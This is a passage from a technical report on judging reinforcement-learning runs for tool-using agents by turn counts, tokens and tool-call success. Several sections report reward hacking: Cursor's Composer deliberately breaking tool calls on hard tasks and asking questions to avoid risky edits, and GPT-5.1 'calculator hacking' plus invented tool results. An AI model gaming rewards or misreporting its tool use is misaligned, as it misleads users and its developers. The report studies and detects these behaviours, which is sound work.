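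A fall in tokens per turn is just as ambiguous. The model may have dropped useless restatement, started calculating in code, or stopped checking its work. The evidence that an intermediate length is best also suggests that we can't choose a run by always favoring longer or shorter turns. A model could improve by writing more or less per turn, depending on whether it began below or above the best length for its tasks.

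## Tool-call success

Tool-call success comes closer to measuring how well a model works than turn count or tokens per turn, which measure how much it does. But a rising rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is becoming more skilled. The rate also depends on which calls the logging code includes and which it counts as successful, and a model can raise it by attempting less.

### Parsed, executed and useful

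If a call has to parse before it can execute, and execute before its result can help, the share of all calls that help is a product:

$$P(\text{helps}) = P(\text{parses}) \times P(\text{executes} \mid \text{parses}) \times P(\text{helps} \mid \text{executes})$$

A training log usually covers only the first two factors.

| Share of calls (invented) | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
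| Parse | 90% | 99% |
| Execute, of those that parse | 90% | 90% |
| Help, of those that execute | 60% | 50% |
| Execute, of all calls | 81% | 89% |
| Help, of all calls | 49% | 45% |

The late checkpoint's logged success rate is eight points higher because the model makes fewer formatting mistakes, but a smaller share of its calls are useful.

It is easy to find calls in real logs that execute, and so count as successes, but achieve nothing. nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* analyses two coding agents on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often reran the same passing tests without having changed the source code.

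The product also assumes that a call can't help if it returns an error, which is often wrong in programming. When a model runs a unit test (a short program that checks one piece of code) and the test fails, the tool has worked, because it has shown that the code is wrong. The test runner pytest exits with status 1 if any test fails, and the search program grep does the same if it finds no match, so a counter that treats every non-zero status as an error would record both as failed calls.

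The default instructions of SWE-agent, the scaffold that ran both agents, tell the model to write a script that reproduces the bug and run it "to confirm the error". If a counter treats that error as a failed tool call, a model that follows the instruction correctly lowers its own success rate. nilenso avoids this problem by labelling a test run as failed only if the shell itself reports an error.

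Penalising failed tests would also discourage the most informative ones. If the model gives a test a 99% chance of passing, the result provides about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit if it gives the test a 50% chance.

Genuine errors can help too. A "file not found" message rules out one location, and a model can use that information by looking elsewhere instead of resending the same command. A developer can distinguish these two responses by logging how often a failed call is followed by a different call that succeeds.

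### What the rate divides by

Suppose the models from two runs attempt the same tasks. Run A's model opens only files it has already seen in a directory listing. Run B's model also guesses file names and tries commands that may not exist.

| Average per task (invented) | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4 | 10 |
| Calls that execute | 4 | 7 |
| Tool-call success | 100% | 70% |
| Tasks solved | 40% | 55% |

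Choosing by success rate would keep run A and give up 15 points of performance.

Run B could match run A's rate without getting better at using tools. If $w$ of its $c$ calls execute, and it drops a call that would have executed with probability $q$, the expected rate changes from $w/c$ to

$$\frac{w - q}{c - 1}, \quad \text{which is higher than } \frac{w}{c} \text{ whenever } q < \frac{w}{c}$$

Dropping any call that is more likely to fail than the model's average call raises the tool-call success rate. If run B dropped its six riskiest calls, including the three that fail, its rate would reach 100%. But it would also lose the results of the three calls that succeed, which may be why it solves more tasks.

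The same behaviour gives different failure rates depending on whether failures are counted per call, per turn or per rollout. Suppose that each rollout in run B makes ten calls, two per turn, and that each call fails independently with a probability of 30%. Then 30% of calls fail, 51% of turns contain a failed call, and 97% of rollouts contain one. Someone comparing one project's per-call rate with another's per-turn rate would see a difference in skill that doesn't exist.

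Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, define each quantity separately. Tool Attempt is the average number of calls a model tries per task. Tool Success is the average number that execute, so despite its name it is a count, and a model can raise it by making more calls. The rate comes from the Attempt-Success Gap:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Tool Attempt} - \text{Tool Success}}{\text{Tool Attempt}} \times 100$$

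Two further measures classify failures by cause. The Hallucinated Tool Rate is the share of attempts that name a nonexistent tool, and the Syntax Error Rate is the share with a malformed call or invalid arguments. For the smallest model before training, the gap was 18.9%, and calls to nonexistent tools made up 18.1 of those points. From this breakdown, a developer would know to work on tool names, which the gap alone would not show.

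The same model attempted 7.11 calls per task, of which 5.64 executed, so 20.7% of attempted calls pooled across tasks did not execute. The published figure is 18.9%, evidently because it averages each task's own ratio, the same averaging problem described at the start of training logs.

### A near-perfect rate with few answers

Ouajdi and colleagues used these measures to compare versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They tested the original models with and without reasoning, then trained the reasoning versions to imitate 1,000 examples of correct tool use, without reinforcement learning. One form of training covered only the tool calls and final answers, and the other also covered the written reasoning. Each model then attempted 200 new tasks in finance, research planning, supply chains and music search, with at most eight turns per task. A failed call returned an error message,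 and the model could try again.

| Model | Calls attempted per task | Calls that failed | Tasks with a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no reasoning | 7.11 | 18.87% | 21.0% |
| 4B, reasoning | 6.37 | 6.11% | 41.0% |
| 4B, trained on calls and answers | 5.33 | 0.23% | 59.5% |
| 4B, trained on reasoning as well | 4.99 | 0.64% | 35.0% |
| 9B, no reasoning | 6.80 | 19.60% | 25.0% |
| 9B, reasoning | 5.52 | 0.07% | 53.5% |
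| 9B, trained on calls and answers | 4.04 | 0.07% | 86.0% |
| 9B, trained on reasoning as well | 6.68 | 0.05% | 17.5% |

The model with the fewest failed calls answered the fewest tasks. It also had the highest Tool Success count (6.68), while the model that answered the most tasks had the lowest (4.04).

Across all eight models, the Spearman correlation between a low failure rate and the share of tasks answered is only 0.24. Without the last model in the table, it is 0.86. The failure rate would have been a reasonable guide for the other seven models, but a developer could not have told from the rate alone that the eighth was an exception.

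The last model may have gone wrong by starting sensibly and then calling tools until its eight turns ran out, although the paper does not confirm this. Its opening calls matched the reference solution about as well as those of the 9B model trained on calls and answers (0.40 against 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its full sequence of calls was much less similar to the reference than the 9B model's (0.23 against 0.38). Extra calls lower this second score.

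The failure rates of the two trained 9B models differ by 0.02 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of either rate. Almost every call from both models executes, so the failure rate can no longer distinguish them, even though their answer rates differ by 68.5 points. A success rate is most informative while a model is still learning the format and the names of its tools, and much less informative once nearly all calls execute.

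The share of tasks answered is a weak measure of quality because wrong answers count too. Even the model that did best on this test reproduced only 9.8% of the numbers in the reference answers. The number of calls attempted correlated more strongly with tasks answered (−0.79) than the failure rate did. This probably reflects the eight-turn limit, since a model that uses every turn for a tool call has none left for its answer. In the *ToolTurns* comparison, the number of calls was almost unrelated to success.

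### Many failed calls and many solved tasks

nilenso found the opposite combination. The analysis covers runs from October 2025 in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each attempted 730 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with SWE-agent. It reports that GPT-5's tool calls failed in about 20% of its steps, where a step is roughly a turn. GPT-5 still solved 36.3% of the tasks, against 43.7% for Sonnet.

In the post's table of step types, the categories marked as failed add up to about 13.5% of GPT-5's steps, so the 20% figure presumably uses a broader definition. The same categories add up to about 0.3% of Sonnet's steps. By that count, GPT-5's steps failed some 50 times as often, yet its solve rate was only 7 percentage points lower.

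Many of the failures occurred because GPT-5 kept calling `apply_patch`, the main editing tool in OpenAI's Codex software, and SWE-agent did not provide it. The low success rate is therefore partly due to a mismatch between the model and the scaffold. A developer who saw such a rate in a training log might do better to add the missing tool, or rename an existing one, than to discard the checkpoint.

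nilenso states that nobody knows how the failed calls affected the outcomes. They cost turns at the very least, and GPT-5 might have solved more tasks without them. The two models also differ in much else, including how often they test their work. Adding `apply_patch` to SWE-agent and rerunning the same tasks would be a fairly direct test.

### How far the scores move without any change in the model

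Liu and colleagues measured how much the test set-up changes scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions in response to users' requests.

In a test of five models with ten random seeds each, scores on single requests were stable, but scores on longer conversations varied by up to about 3% between seeds, because an early difference changes the rest of the conversation.

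They then changed how the software presents the conversation so far. In the native format, each earlier message keeps its own role, such as user, model or tool. Some research code packs the entire history into a single user message. Both formats contain the same information, but all three models tested scored about 6% to 8% higher on multi-turn tasks with the native format. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history, which software often deletes to save space, raised reasoning models' scores by another 2% to 5%.

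The last change added a few instructions about multi-turn conversations to the system prompt, which raised Qwen3-4B's score at least as much as reinforcement learning did. A team that improved its prompt between two runs could therefore wrongly credit the whole gain to the second run's configuration.

Training can also lower scores. Qwen3-4B scored 22.7% on the multi-turn tasks before training, 20.2% after training on about 700 single requests, and 15.9% after training on the same number of multi-turn examples. Each result comes from one training run. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in the longer examples and make them a noisy training signal. Changing the conversation format could shift the score by about as much as this 6.8-point drop, so a comparison that didn't keep the format fixed could hide the drop or double it.

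BFCL grades whether calls are correct, which is a stricter test than whether they execute. The same influences affect the success rate logged in training, and so do faults in the tools themselves.

### Discarded calls in Composer's training

In the examples so far, a developer reads tool-call success from a log. The measure behaves differently once tool calls affect the reward, even by accident.

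Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. The company serves a checkpoint to its users, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours.

At first, the training code discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

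An invented example shows how discarding examples can have this effect, although a discarded example contributes nothing to the update. On live traffic each request normally gets one response, so there is no group of eight attempts to compare. Suppose instead that the advantage is the reward (1 or 0) minus the average over all tasks, which is 0.5. Each update multiplies the share of every kind of attempt by $1 + 0.2 \times$ its advantage, then rescales the shares to sum to 100%. On hard tasks, this gives:

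| Attempt (invented) | Share before | Share after, broken calls discarded | Share after, broken calls count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 20% | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Fails | 60% | 56.3% | 57.4% |
| Breaks the call | 20% | 20.8% | 19.1% |

When the code discards broken calls on hard tasks, their share grows because the update makes failures less likely and shifts some of that probability to broken calls. On easy tasks, their share shrinks. If 80% of attempts succeed, 10% fail and 10% break the call, the share of broken calls falls to 9.3%. The model would thus come to break its calls mainly on hard tasks, as Cursor observed. With GRPO's comparison inside each group, the advantages of the remaining rollouts would cancel out, so discarding broken calls would leave their share unchanged in this idealised update.

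Cursor's repair was to keep the broken calls and count them as negative examples, as in the last column.

Tool-call success could have revealed this exploit. A rising share of calls that don't parse, concentrated in tasks the model usually fails, would be hard to explain any other way. But the developer has to calculate the rate before the filter runs. The filter kept only examples in which every call was valid, so a rate computed from the training data would have stayed at 100%.

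A second exploit would not have shown up in the tool-call success rate. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are often welcome, but a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Asking a question doesn't cause a tool call to fail, and leaving out the riskiest edits would tend to raise the success rate. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits, and then changed the reward.

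Cursor also tracks two measures that better reflect usefulness. In a comparison on live users, an improved version of Composer 1.5 increased the share of its edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Both measures depend on what users do after the call, so a model can't improve them just by writing calls that execute.

### Success rate as half of the reward

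*One Tool Is Enough* put tool-call success into the reward on purpose. Its agent, RepoNavigator, reads a bug report and has to name the functions that need changing. It has a single tool, `jump`, which takes the name of a symbol, such as a function or class, and returns its definition. The reward for a rollout $\tau$ is

$$R = 0.5 \times \text{DICE}(\hat{Y}, Y^*) + 0.5 \times S(\tau)$$

where $S(\tau)$ is the share of the rollout's calls that succeed. DICE measures the overlap between the predicted functions $\hat{Y}$ and the correct ones $Y^*$, as twice the number they share divided by the sum of their sizes. If the model names three functions, the right answer has two and they share one, DICE is 2/5, or 0.4.

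A call fails if its format is wrong, the symbol it names does not exist, or the tool stops unexpectedly. The software forces each call into a valid format as the model writes it, so $S$ mostly measures whether the model names symbols that exist. A jump to a real but irrelevant function counts as a success.

With equal weights, a ten-point rise in success rate adds as much reward as a ten-point rise in accuracy. A rollout that makes one safe, successful jump and scores 0.2 on DICE earns a reward of 0.60. A rollout with a better answer, scoring 0.4, earns only 0.55 if seven of its ten jumps succeed.

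GRPO can amplify this on hard tasks. Suppose that all eight rollouts in a group give entirely wrong answers, four with a tool-call success rate of 100% and four with 90%. Their rewards are 0.50 and 0.45. After division by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had solved the task and four had failed. On tasks that the model can't solve, the update therefore reinforces only successful tool calls. This is the kind of pressure behind Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people or algorithms optimise it.

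Rollouts without calls have no success rate, so the code also needs a rule for them. Setting $S$ to 1 gives half of the maximum reward to a rollout that ignores the tool, while setting it to 0 lets a rollout earn that half with one trivial jump.

The results give little sign that RepoNavigator had this problem. On SWE-bench Verified, training raised the average overlap score for functions from 16.2% to 27.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 27.1% to 34.1% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The paper also reports that the method is insensitive to the weight on the success rate, which suggests that this term had little effect either way.

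The trained agent did better with a higher turn limit, as described earlier, which is indirect evidence that training did not suppress tool use. An agent that had learned to make one safe jump and stop would have gained nothing from extra turns. Plotting the number of calls per rollout next to the success rate over training checks this directly. A rising success rate suggests better calls if the number of calls holds steady, but if the number falls, the model may only have stopped taking risks.

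### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an exploit they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched. Every tool call can succeed during this exploit. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

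Williams and colleagues classify it as a new form of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without doing what the developer wanted. That implies some part of training favoured it. Rewarding any use of the web tool, regardless of what the call contained, would be enough to produce it, but this is only a plausible guess because the paper does not identify the cause.

Tool-call success could not have revealed the exploit. The call parses, the calculator executes it and the arithmetic may well be correct. If such calls replaced searches that sometimes time out, the success rate would rise. Counting calls would not help either, because an empty call counts the same as a search. Someone has to read the call alongside the answer to see that what the model did differs from what it led the user to believe.

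OpenAI used another language model to flag this behaviour, with instructions that describe it. In live traffic, it flagged 11.0 responses per 100,000 from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Even at GPT-5.4's rate of about one response in 2,800, the behaviour would be too rare to change an average noticeably if the log counted those calls as failures.

Williams and colleagues look for such problems before release by having the new model write the next response in real conversations with an earlier model, then auditing the results. In retrospect, this audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. It was much worse at predicting how common the behaviour would be. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, about 21 times too low, and the researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real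 one. A developer who audits tool use in training faces a similar difficulty if the training tools are simplified copies of the ones users will have.

The same audits track a broader category, in which the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result that no tool produced. Its rate rose from 65.0 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 to 206.8 for GPT-5.4. Tool-call success can miss both errors, because a call may work perfectly before the model misstates its result, and the model may invent a result without making a call.

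## Two runs on one pipeline that learned opposite behaviour

According to the Price equation, the same algorithm can raise turn count on one set of tasks and lower it on another, depending on whether longer attempts succeed more often. There appears to be an example in the OpenThoughts-Agent project. Raoof and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train eight 8-billion-parameter models from the same starting model with the same settings, changing only the training tasks. In the two runs they examined closely, one model came to do more on each task and the other came to do less.

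### Eight runs and their ranking

The starting model was a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned by imitation to fix bugs using a terminal. Each update used 64 tasks with eight rollouts per task, and a rollout earned 1 if its work passed the tests and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, RLOO, compares each rollout with the average of the other seven on its task. With the scaling used here, RLOO's advantages are 8/7 times GRPO's.

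Each finished model then made three attempts at every task in three benchmarks: 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and two sets of terminal tasks, OpenThoughts-TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench (100) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymethods2test | 35.7% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 21.7% |
| r2egym | 28.7% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 17.4% |
| nemotron-code-oracle | 25.0% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
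| inferredbugs | 26.0% | 14.3% | 6.4% | 15.6% |
| llm-verifier-freelancer | 22.3% | 14.9% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| swesmith | 24.3% | 14.3% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| code-contests | 23.7% | 13.8% | 7.9% | 15.1% |
| nl2bash | 21.0% | 14.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| None (starting model) | 23.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% | 15.1% |

The best and worst runs are 7.6 points apart. To see how much of this gap could be chance, Raoof and colleagues compared three near-identical runs on pymethods2test. The runs averaged 21.7%, 21.2% and 19.7%, a range of about 2 points. Even the weakest of the three beat every run on other data, so pymethods2test's lead is unlikely to be luck.

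The order of the other seven runs is much less certain. Four of them finished within half a point of the starting model. The seven span 3.3 points, and equally good runs would be expected to span about three if they varied as much as the replicates.

The replicates may be even more alike than the paper describes. It distinguishes one of them by its learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but its list of settings gives the same rate for the main run, as does the model card for the released checkpoint, OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent-8B-RL*.

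The winning tasks don't closely resemble the benchmarks. They are competitive-programming problems rewritten as single Python functions, with solutions of about 20 lines, and they don't require navigating a repository or editing several files. Their source, pymethods2test, ranked 85th when Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks for imitation, so a developer who used that ranking to choose reinforcement learning data would have discarded the best source.

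### More work in one run, less in the other

Raoof and colleagues compared the pymethods2test run with the llm-verifier-freelancer run, which trained on freelance-style tasks. They chose the freelancer run because it was the strongest alternative on benchmarks further from the training data. The behavioural figures below are changes from the starting model.

| Measure | pymethods2test | llm-verifier-freelancer |
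|---|---|---|
| Turns, as the paper counts them | +32% | −11% |
| Tool calls | +31% | −8% |
| Thinking tokens | +116% | −42% |
| Self-correcting phrases | +81% | −59% |
| Tokens per conversation | +29% | +1% |
| Judge prefers the trained model | 83% | 73% |
| Training reward | 0.47, peak of 0.51, then 0.14 | 0.54, rising to 0.73 |
| Benchmark average after training | 21.7% | 15.3% |

GPT-5 judged 30 pairs of transcripts per run, each comparing the starting model with the trained model on the same task. It preferred the trained model in 25 pairs for pymethods2test and 22 for freelancer. With 30 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 66% to 93% and 56% to 86%, so these preferences don't show which run was better. GPT-5 also never compared the two trained models directly. Its verdicts do suggest that both longer and shorter work can be an improvement. On one finance task, it preferred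 the freelancer model's attempt, which took 12 turns and 6 tool calls, to the starting model's, which took 113 turns and 55 calls.

That example also suggests that the two runs were measured on different tasks, which is a problem for the comparison. Both runs began from the same model, so on the same tasks their "before" figures should match, but they are far apart. The starting model used 0.63 self-correcting phrases per rollout in the pymethods2test comparison and 19.7 in the freelancer comparison. It averaged 40.5 turns in the first and about 71 in the second (calculated from a fall of 7.8 turns, or 11%). The pymethods2test figures come from bug fixes in SWE-bench. The freelancer figures must come from other tasks, probably financial research, because the paper takes its example and its before-and-after scores for that run from a finance benchmark.

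Some of the contrast could therefore come from the difference between fixing bugs and researching companies. The pymethods2test model might also work more briefly on finance tasks, and even on bug fixes it shortened its work in 8 of the 30 pairs. Both models attempted the same 100 SWE-bench tasks for the ranking, so comparing their transcripts on those tasks would be a much better test.

### What the counts mean

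The pymethods2test run has a full set of before-and-after figures, averaged over 300 rollouts on the 100 bug fixes. The errors per call are calculated here from the published averages.

| Average per rollout | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, as the paper counts them | 40.5 | 53.3 | +32% |
| Model messages | 20.0 | 26.3 | +31% |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 | +31% |
| Tool responses | 18.5 | 24.6 | +33% |
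| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 | +48% |
| Errors per tool response | 31.6% | 35.8% | +4.1 points |
| Errors per tool call | 18.8% | 21.5% | +2.7 points |
| Tokens the model wrote | 4,254 | 6,499 | +53% |
| Thinking tokens | 30.3 | 65.4 | +116% |

The paper's turn counts are about twice the number of model messages, so they evidently include messages from both sides. By this report's definition, the model went from 20.0 turns to 26.3, almost the same percentage increase as in the paper's counts.

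The published error rate of 35.8% is 8.8 errors divided by 24.6 tool responses. The paper calls it a per-call rate, but dividing by the 40.9 tool calls gives 21.5%. The two differ because the model often sends several calls in one message and gets a single response. Either way the rate rose, and Raoof and colleagues are right that most of the extra errors come from making more calls. At the old rate per response, 24.6 responses would have contained about 7.8 errors, so the extra responses account for roughly two thirds of the increase. The remaining third arose because the trained model's calls were somewhat more likely to fail.

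Thinking tokens doubled, but they accounted for only 35 of the 2,245 additional tokens per rollout. Even after training, marked thinking made up about 1% of what the model wrote. The model may also reason in its ordinary text, which these counts would miss. It is more useful to split the 53% increase in tokens into a 31% rise in turns and a rise of about 16% in tokens per turn, which multiply to give the total.

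### Which run each rule would have kept

Suppose a developer had these two runs and could keep only one.

| Rule | Run it keeps | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Highest final training reward | freelancer | 0.73 against 0.14 |
| Highest peak training reward | freelancer | 0.73 against 0.51 |
| Fewest turns, by change from the start | freelancer | −11% against +32% |
| Fewest turns, by published average | pymethods2test | 53 against about 63 |
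| Lowest tool-error rate | probably freelancer | rose for pymethods2test; not given for freelancer |
| Highest benchmark average | pymethods2test | 21.7% against 15.3% |

A developer using the turn-count rule would choose a different run depending on whether they compared average turn counts or changes in turn count, because the averages come from different tasks. The tool-error rule is hard to apply because there is no error rate for the freelancer run, though the rate probably fell, since the judge described that model as having escaped loops of malformed tool arguments. On the SWE-bench figures, a developer using the tool-error rule would have chosen the untrained starting model over the pymethods2test model.

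Training reward fails for a simpler reason. A reward of 0.73 on one set of tasks and 0.51 on another are like marks from two different exams. Nor does it help to compare how much each run improved. The paper gives reward curves for five of the eight runs:

| Training tasks | Training reward | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| nemotron-code-oracle | 0.06 → 0.36 | 16.2% |
| inferredbugs | 0.21 → 0.46 | 15.6% |
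| llm-verifier-freelancer | 0.54 → 0.73 | 15.3% |
| code-contests | 0.06 → 0.14 | 15.1% |
| pymethods2test | 0.47 → 0.51 at its peak | 21.7% |

The run that gained least on its training tasks did best on the benchmarks. Reward can rise because a model gets better at something specific to its training tasks, but five runs with one outlier are too few to estimate how often that happens.

The benchmark rule looks best partly because the benchmark average is also being used as the measure of success. The choice is less clear for a developer building a finance agent. The freelancer run raised the finance benchmark score from 17.3% to 22.4% over 156 rollouts, a gain of only about one standard error. The pymethods2test model scored 22.7% on the same benchmark in the main results, so even this developer has no reason, based on these scores, to prefer the freelancer run.

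### The collapse and the exported checkpoint

The reward on pymethods2test hovered around 0.5 for most of the run, peaked near step 35, and had fallen to about 0.14 when the run ended at step 48. OpenThoughts confirms that the released checkpoint comes from step 45. Raoof and colleagues say this was before the collapse, so the reward would have fallen in the last three steps.

The fall could have been that fast. A step took just under an hour and the published curve averages over four-hour periods, so its last point covers about four steps. But the paper describes turns and thinking rising sharply in more than one of the final periods, so the model's behaviour had probably begun to deteriorate by step 45. The software exported a checkpoint every five steps, so step 45 was the last scheduled export. The developers may have kept the latest checkpoint available, and the run might have yielded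 a much worse model if it had reached step 50.

By the end, about 80% of rollouts were timing out and receiving zero reward, so the average reward could not exceed about 0.20. An average of 0.14 means that roughly 70% of the rollouts that finished were successful. These were probably the easier tasks, but the model could still solve problems and was taking too long to do so. The benchmark tests gave 8-billion-parameter models twice the standard time limit, so a checkpoint that was already slowing down would have timed out less often there than in training.

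Tool calls and tool errors per rollout both fell during the collapse, while messages became longer and more numerous. A developer tracking tool errors would have seen an improvement as the reward disappeared. The share of rollouts that timed out was a much better warning. In the freelancer run, it stayed between 18% and 36%.

Training reward is more useful for choosing a checkpoint within one run, where the tasks stay the same. LAION's *seqnorm-tis-shaped (step 40)*, from an open-source AI research organisation, describes a later run on the same kind of tasks whose developers chose step 40 of 80 this way. They used a smoothed reward, to avoid picking a lucky step. Featherless' *laion/a3-rl-DCAgent_exp_rpt_pymethods2test-v3-10-8B* (2026) gives the formula's weight for another related run, where the developers kept step 10 and rejected degenerate later ones. With $r_t$ as the reward at step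 $t$, the smoothed value is

$$m_t = \tfrac{1}{3}\, r_t + \tfrac{2}{3}\, m_{t-1}$$

This rule would probably have chosen a checkpoint near step 35 or 40 of the collapsing run, avoiding the worst of the collapse without using any behavioural measure. However, nobody has reported whether those checkpoints score better or worse than step 45.

Raoof and colleagues attribute the collapse to the same pressure to explore that produced the gains. LAION's *stageC-pbs-80-8B* used the same starting model and family of tasks but ended at step 80 with a reward of 0.56, which suggests that the tasks alone were not enough to cause the collapse. Several settings differed in that run, including how the loss averages over tokens and a correction for rollouts from an older version of the model. The original run accepted rollouts from weights up to 16 steps old, a third of its length, so stale data is another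 possible cause. Another variant, LAION's *ablation-pymethods2test-seqmean-arm0-30-8B*, changes how the loss averages, which could help separate these explanations.

### Was the expansion reward hacking?

A model that works longer and earns more reward might be exploiting the grader instead of solving the tasks. Raoof and colleagues cite three observations from the behavioural data as evidence against this.

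They point out that the trained model made more broken tool calls, the opposite of what they would expect from a model gaming a fragile parser. This is a fair point about the parser, but the reward depended on the tests, and a model that had found a way to fool the tests could still make any number of failed calls. The small rise in the error rate is therefore evidence about the model's competence with tools, but little evidence of how it earned its reward.

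They also observe that calls marking the task as complete rose from 1.9% to 3.0% of all tool calls, which they consider inconsistent with a model that had learned to stop early. The rise seems at least as consistent with stopping early, since a model that gives up quickly would declare itself finished more often. The 31% increase in calls per rollout is better evidence against early stopping.

Performance on new tasks is much stronger evidence than any of these. On the 100 SWE-bench bug fixes, 18 tasks went from failing to passing and one went from passing to failing. If training had made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. SWE-bench uses its own tests on real repositories, so a trick that worked on the tests for small Python functions would be unlikely to work there.

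The size of the gain is less certain. The score rose by 12 points on these 100 tasks, but Raoof and colleagues report a gain of only 5.4 points from reinforcement learning on the full set of 500. Scores on the smaller set were also used to help identify this run as the best of eight, which probably inflates its score there.

### How the model improved

An average over finished rollouts would have made the successful run look like a failure. Among SWE-bench rollouts that finished without an error or timeout, the average reward fell from 0.652 to 0.541. Counting the unfinished ones as zero, it rose from 0.19 to 0.33. Dividing one by the other gives the share that finished:

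$$\frac{0.19}{0.652} \approx 29\% \qquad \frac{0.33}{0.541} \approx 61\%$$

The trained model finished about twice as many of its rollouts as the starting model, and this accounts for the whole gain. Its success rate among finished rollouts fell, which Raoof and colleagues attribute to its finishing harder tasks that the starting model used to abandon. A developer who dropped timeouts from the average as missing data would have concluded that training had made the model worse, and would have preferred the freelancer run, where the success rate among finished rollouts rose from 0.415 to 0.493.

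This also complicates the explanation based on exploration. Some of the starting model's rollouts may have had few turns because an error cut them off. If training mainly taught the model to avoid those errors, its rollouts would get longer because fewer were cut off, and the extra turns would be a result of the improvement and not its cause. Comparing turn counts only on tasks that both models finished would help distinguish the two explanations.

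Raoof and colleagues describe this run in two ways. In the main text, they credit its success to replacing loops of thinking and searching with a "compact explore, patch, and submit policy". In the appendix, they report more thinking, more tool calls and longer rollouts. The model may have become more direct on some tasks, as the eight shortened pairs suggest, but the appendix describes its average behaviour. Either description could plausibly explain a higher score, so explanations written after the scores are known deserve little weight.

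Their explanation for why this data encouraged exploration has a similar weakness. They argue that pymethods2test gave a medium reward that was hard to improve, so the model gained by trying harder. But the freelancer run also started at a medium reward (0.54, against 0.47 for pymethods2test), and its model learned to do less. Only the training curves showed that one reward was harder to improve than the other. The explanation could be tested against the training logs. If it is right, longer attempts should have succeeded more often than shorter ones among the eight at each pymethods2test task, and less often among those at each freelancer task.

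With only two runs, every measure that differs between them has a run-level correlation of +1 or −1 with the benchmark average. Turns, tool calls, thinking tokens and self-correcting phrases therefore all appear to predict success perfectly here, and so does a falling training reward. Two runs can still provide a counterexample, and the pymethods2test run shows that keeping the run with the highest training reward, or rejecting any run whose tool-error rate rises, can discard the better model.

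Raoof and colleagues could use rollouts they already have to count turns and errors for all eight runs on the same 100 bug fixes. With only eight runs, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 or below about -0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and the pymethods2test run is so far ahead of the others that it could produce such a correlation almost by itself. Its three replicates would be a useful check, because a measure that varies as much among them as it does across the eight runs can't be much use for choosing between runs.

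## Choosing a run by reward and behaviour together

Most developers have both reward and behavioural measures for every run. They can combine these measures in several ways, and the method they use can change which run they choose from the same data.

### Four rules applied to the same runs

Suppose a developer trains six runs from the same starting model and tests each on the same 500 held-out tasks. Turns cost money, so if two runs earn equal reward, the developer prefers the one that uses fewer turns.

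| Run (invented) | Held-out reward | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 48 |
| B | 60% | 34 |
| C | 59% | 22 |
| D | 55% | 14 |
| E | 54% | 25 |
| F | 41% | 3 |

Reward alone would keep run A.

A developer can set a behavioural limit, reject every run outside it and choose the run with the highest reward among the rest. With a limit of 5 to 40 turns, the developer rejects runs A and F and chooses run B. The result depends heavily on the limit, since an upper bound of 50 would bring run A back. A limit therefore needs a reason the developer can state beforehand, such as the turn cap in the finished product.

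A developer can also treat runs with nearly equal rewards as tied and choose among them by behaviour. If "nearly equal" means within three points of the best, runs A, B and C are tied and the developer keeps run C. On 500 tasks, however, the 95% confidence interval for run A's lead over run C is about −3 to 9 points if the errors are independent. The interval would probably be somewhat narrower here because both runs attempted the same tasks, but run A could still be several points better. A developer who would not accept that loss needs a larger test before using this rule.

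A weighted score puts a price on each turn:

$$U = \text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{mean turns}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$ percentage points per turn, run D scores highest at 46.6, ahead of run C at 45.8. Run A scores highest when $\lambda$ is below about 0.12, run C from there to 0.5, run D from 0.5 to about 1.27, and run F above that. Run B, which the behavioural limit selected, never scores highest, because run A or run C beats it at every value of $\lambda$.

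METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, expresses this kind of trade-off as a utility function $U(s,x)$ of score $s$ and expenditure $x$, for people willing to take a position on what each is worth. Here, the developer can use money to weigh turns against reward. If a turn costs 1.2 cents and a solved task is worth $2, each turn costs the equivalent of 0.6 points of reward. The weight is much harder to justify if the developer treats turn count as a sign of quality rather than a cost.

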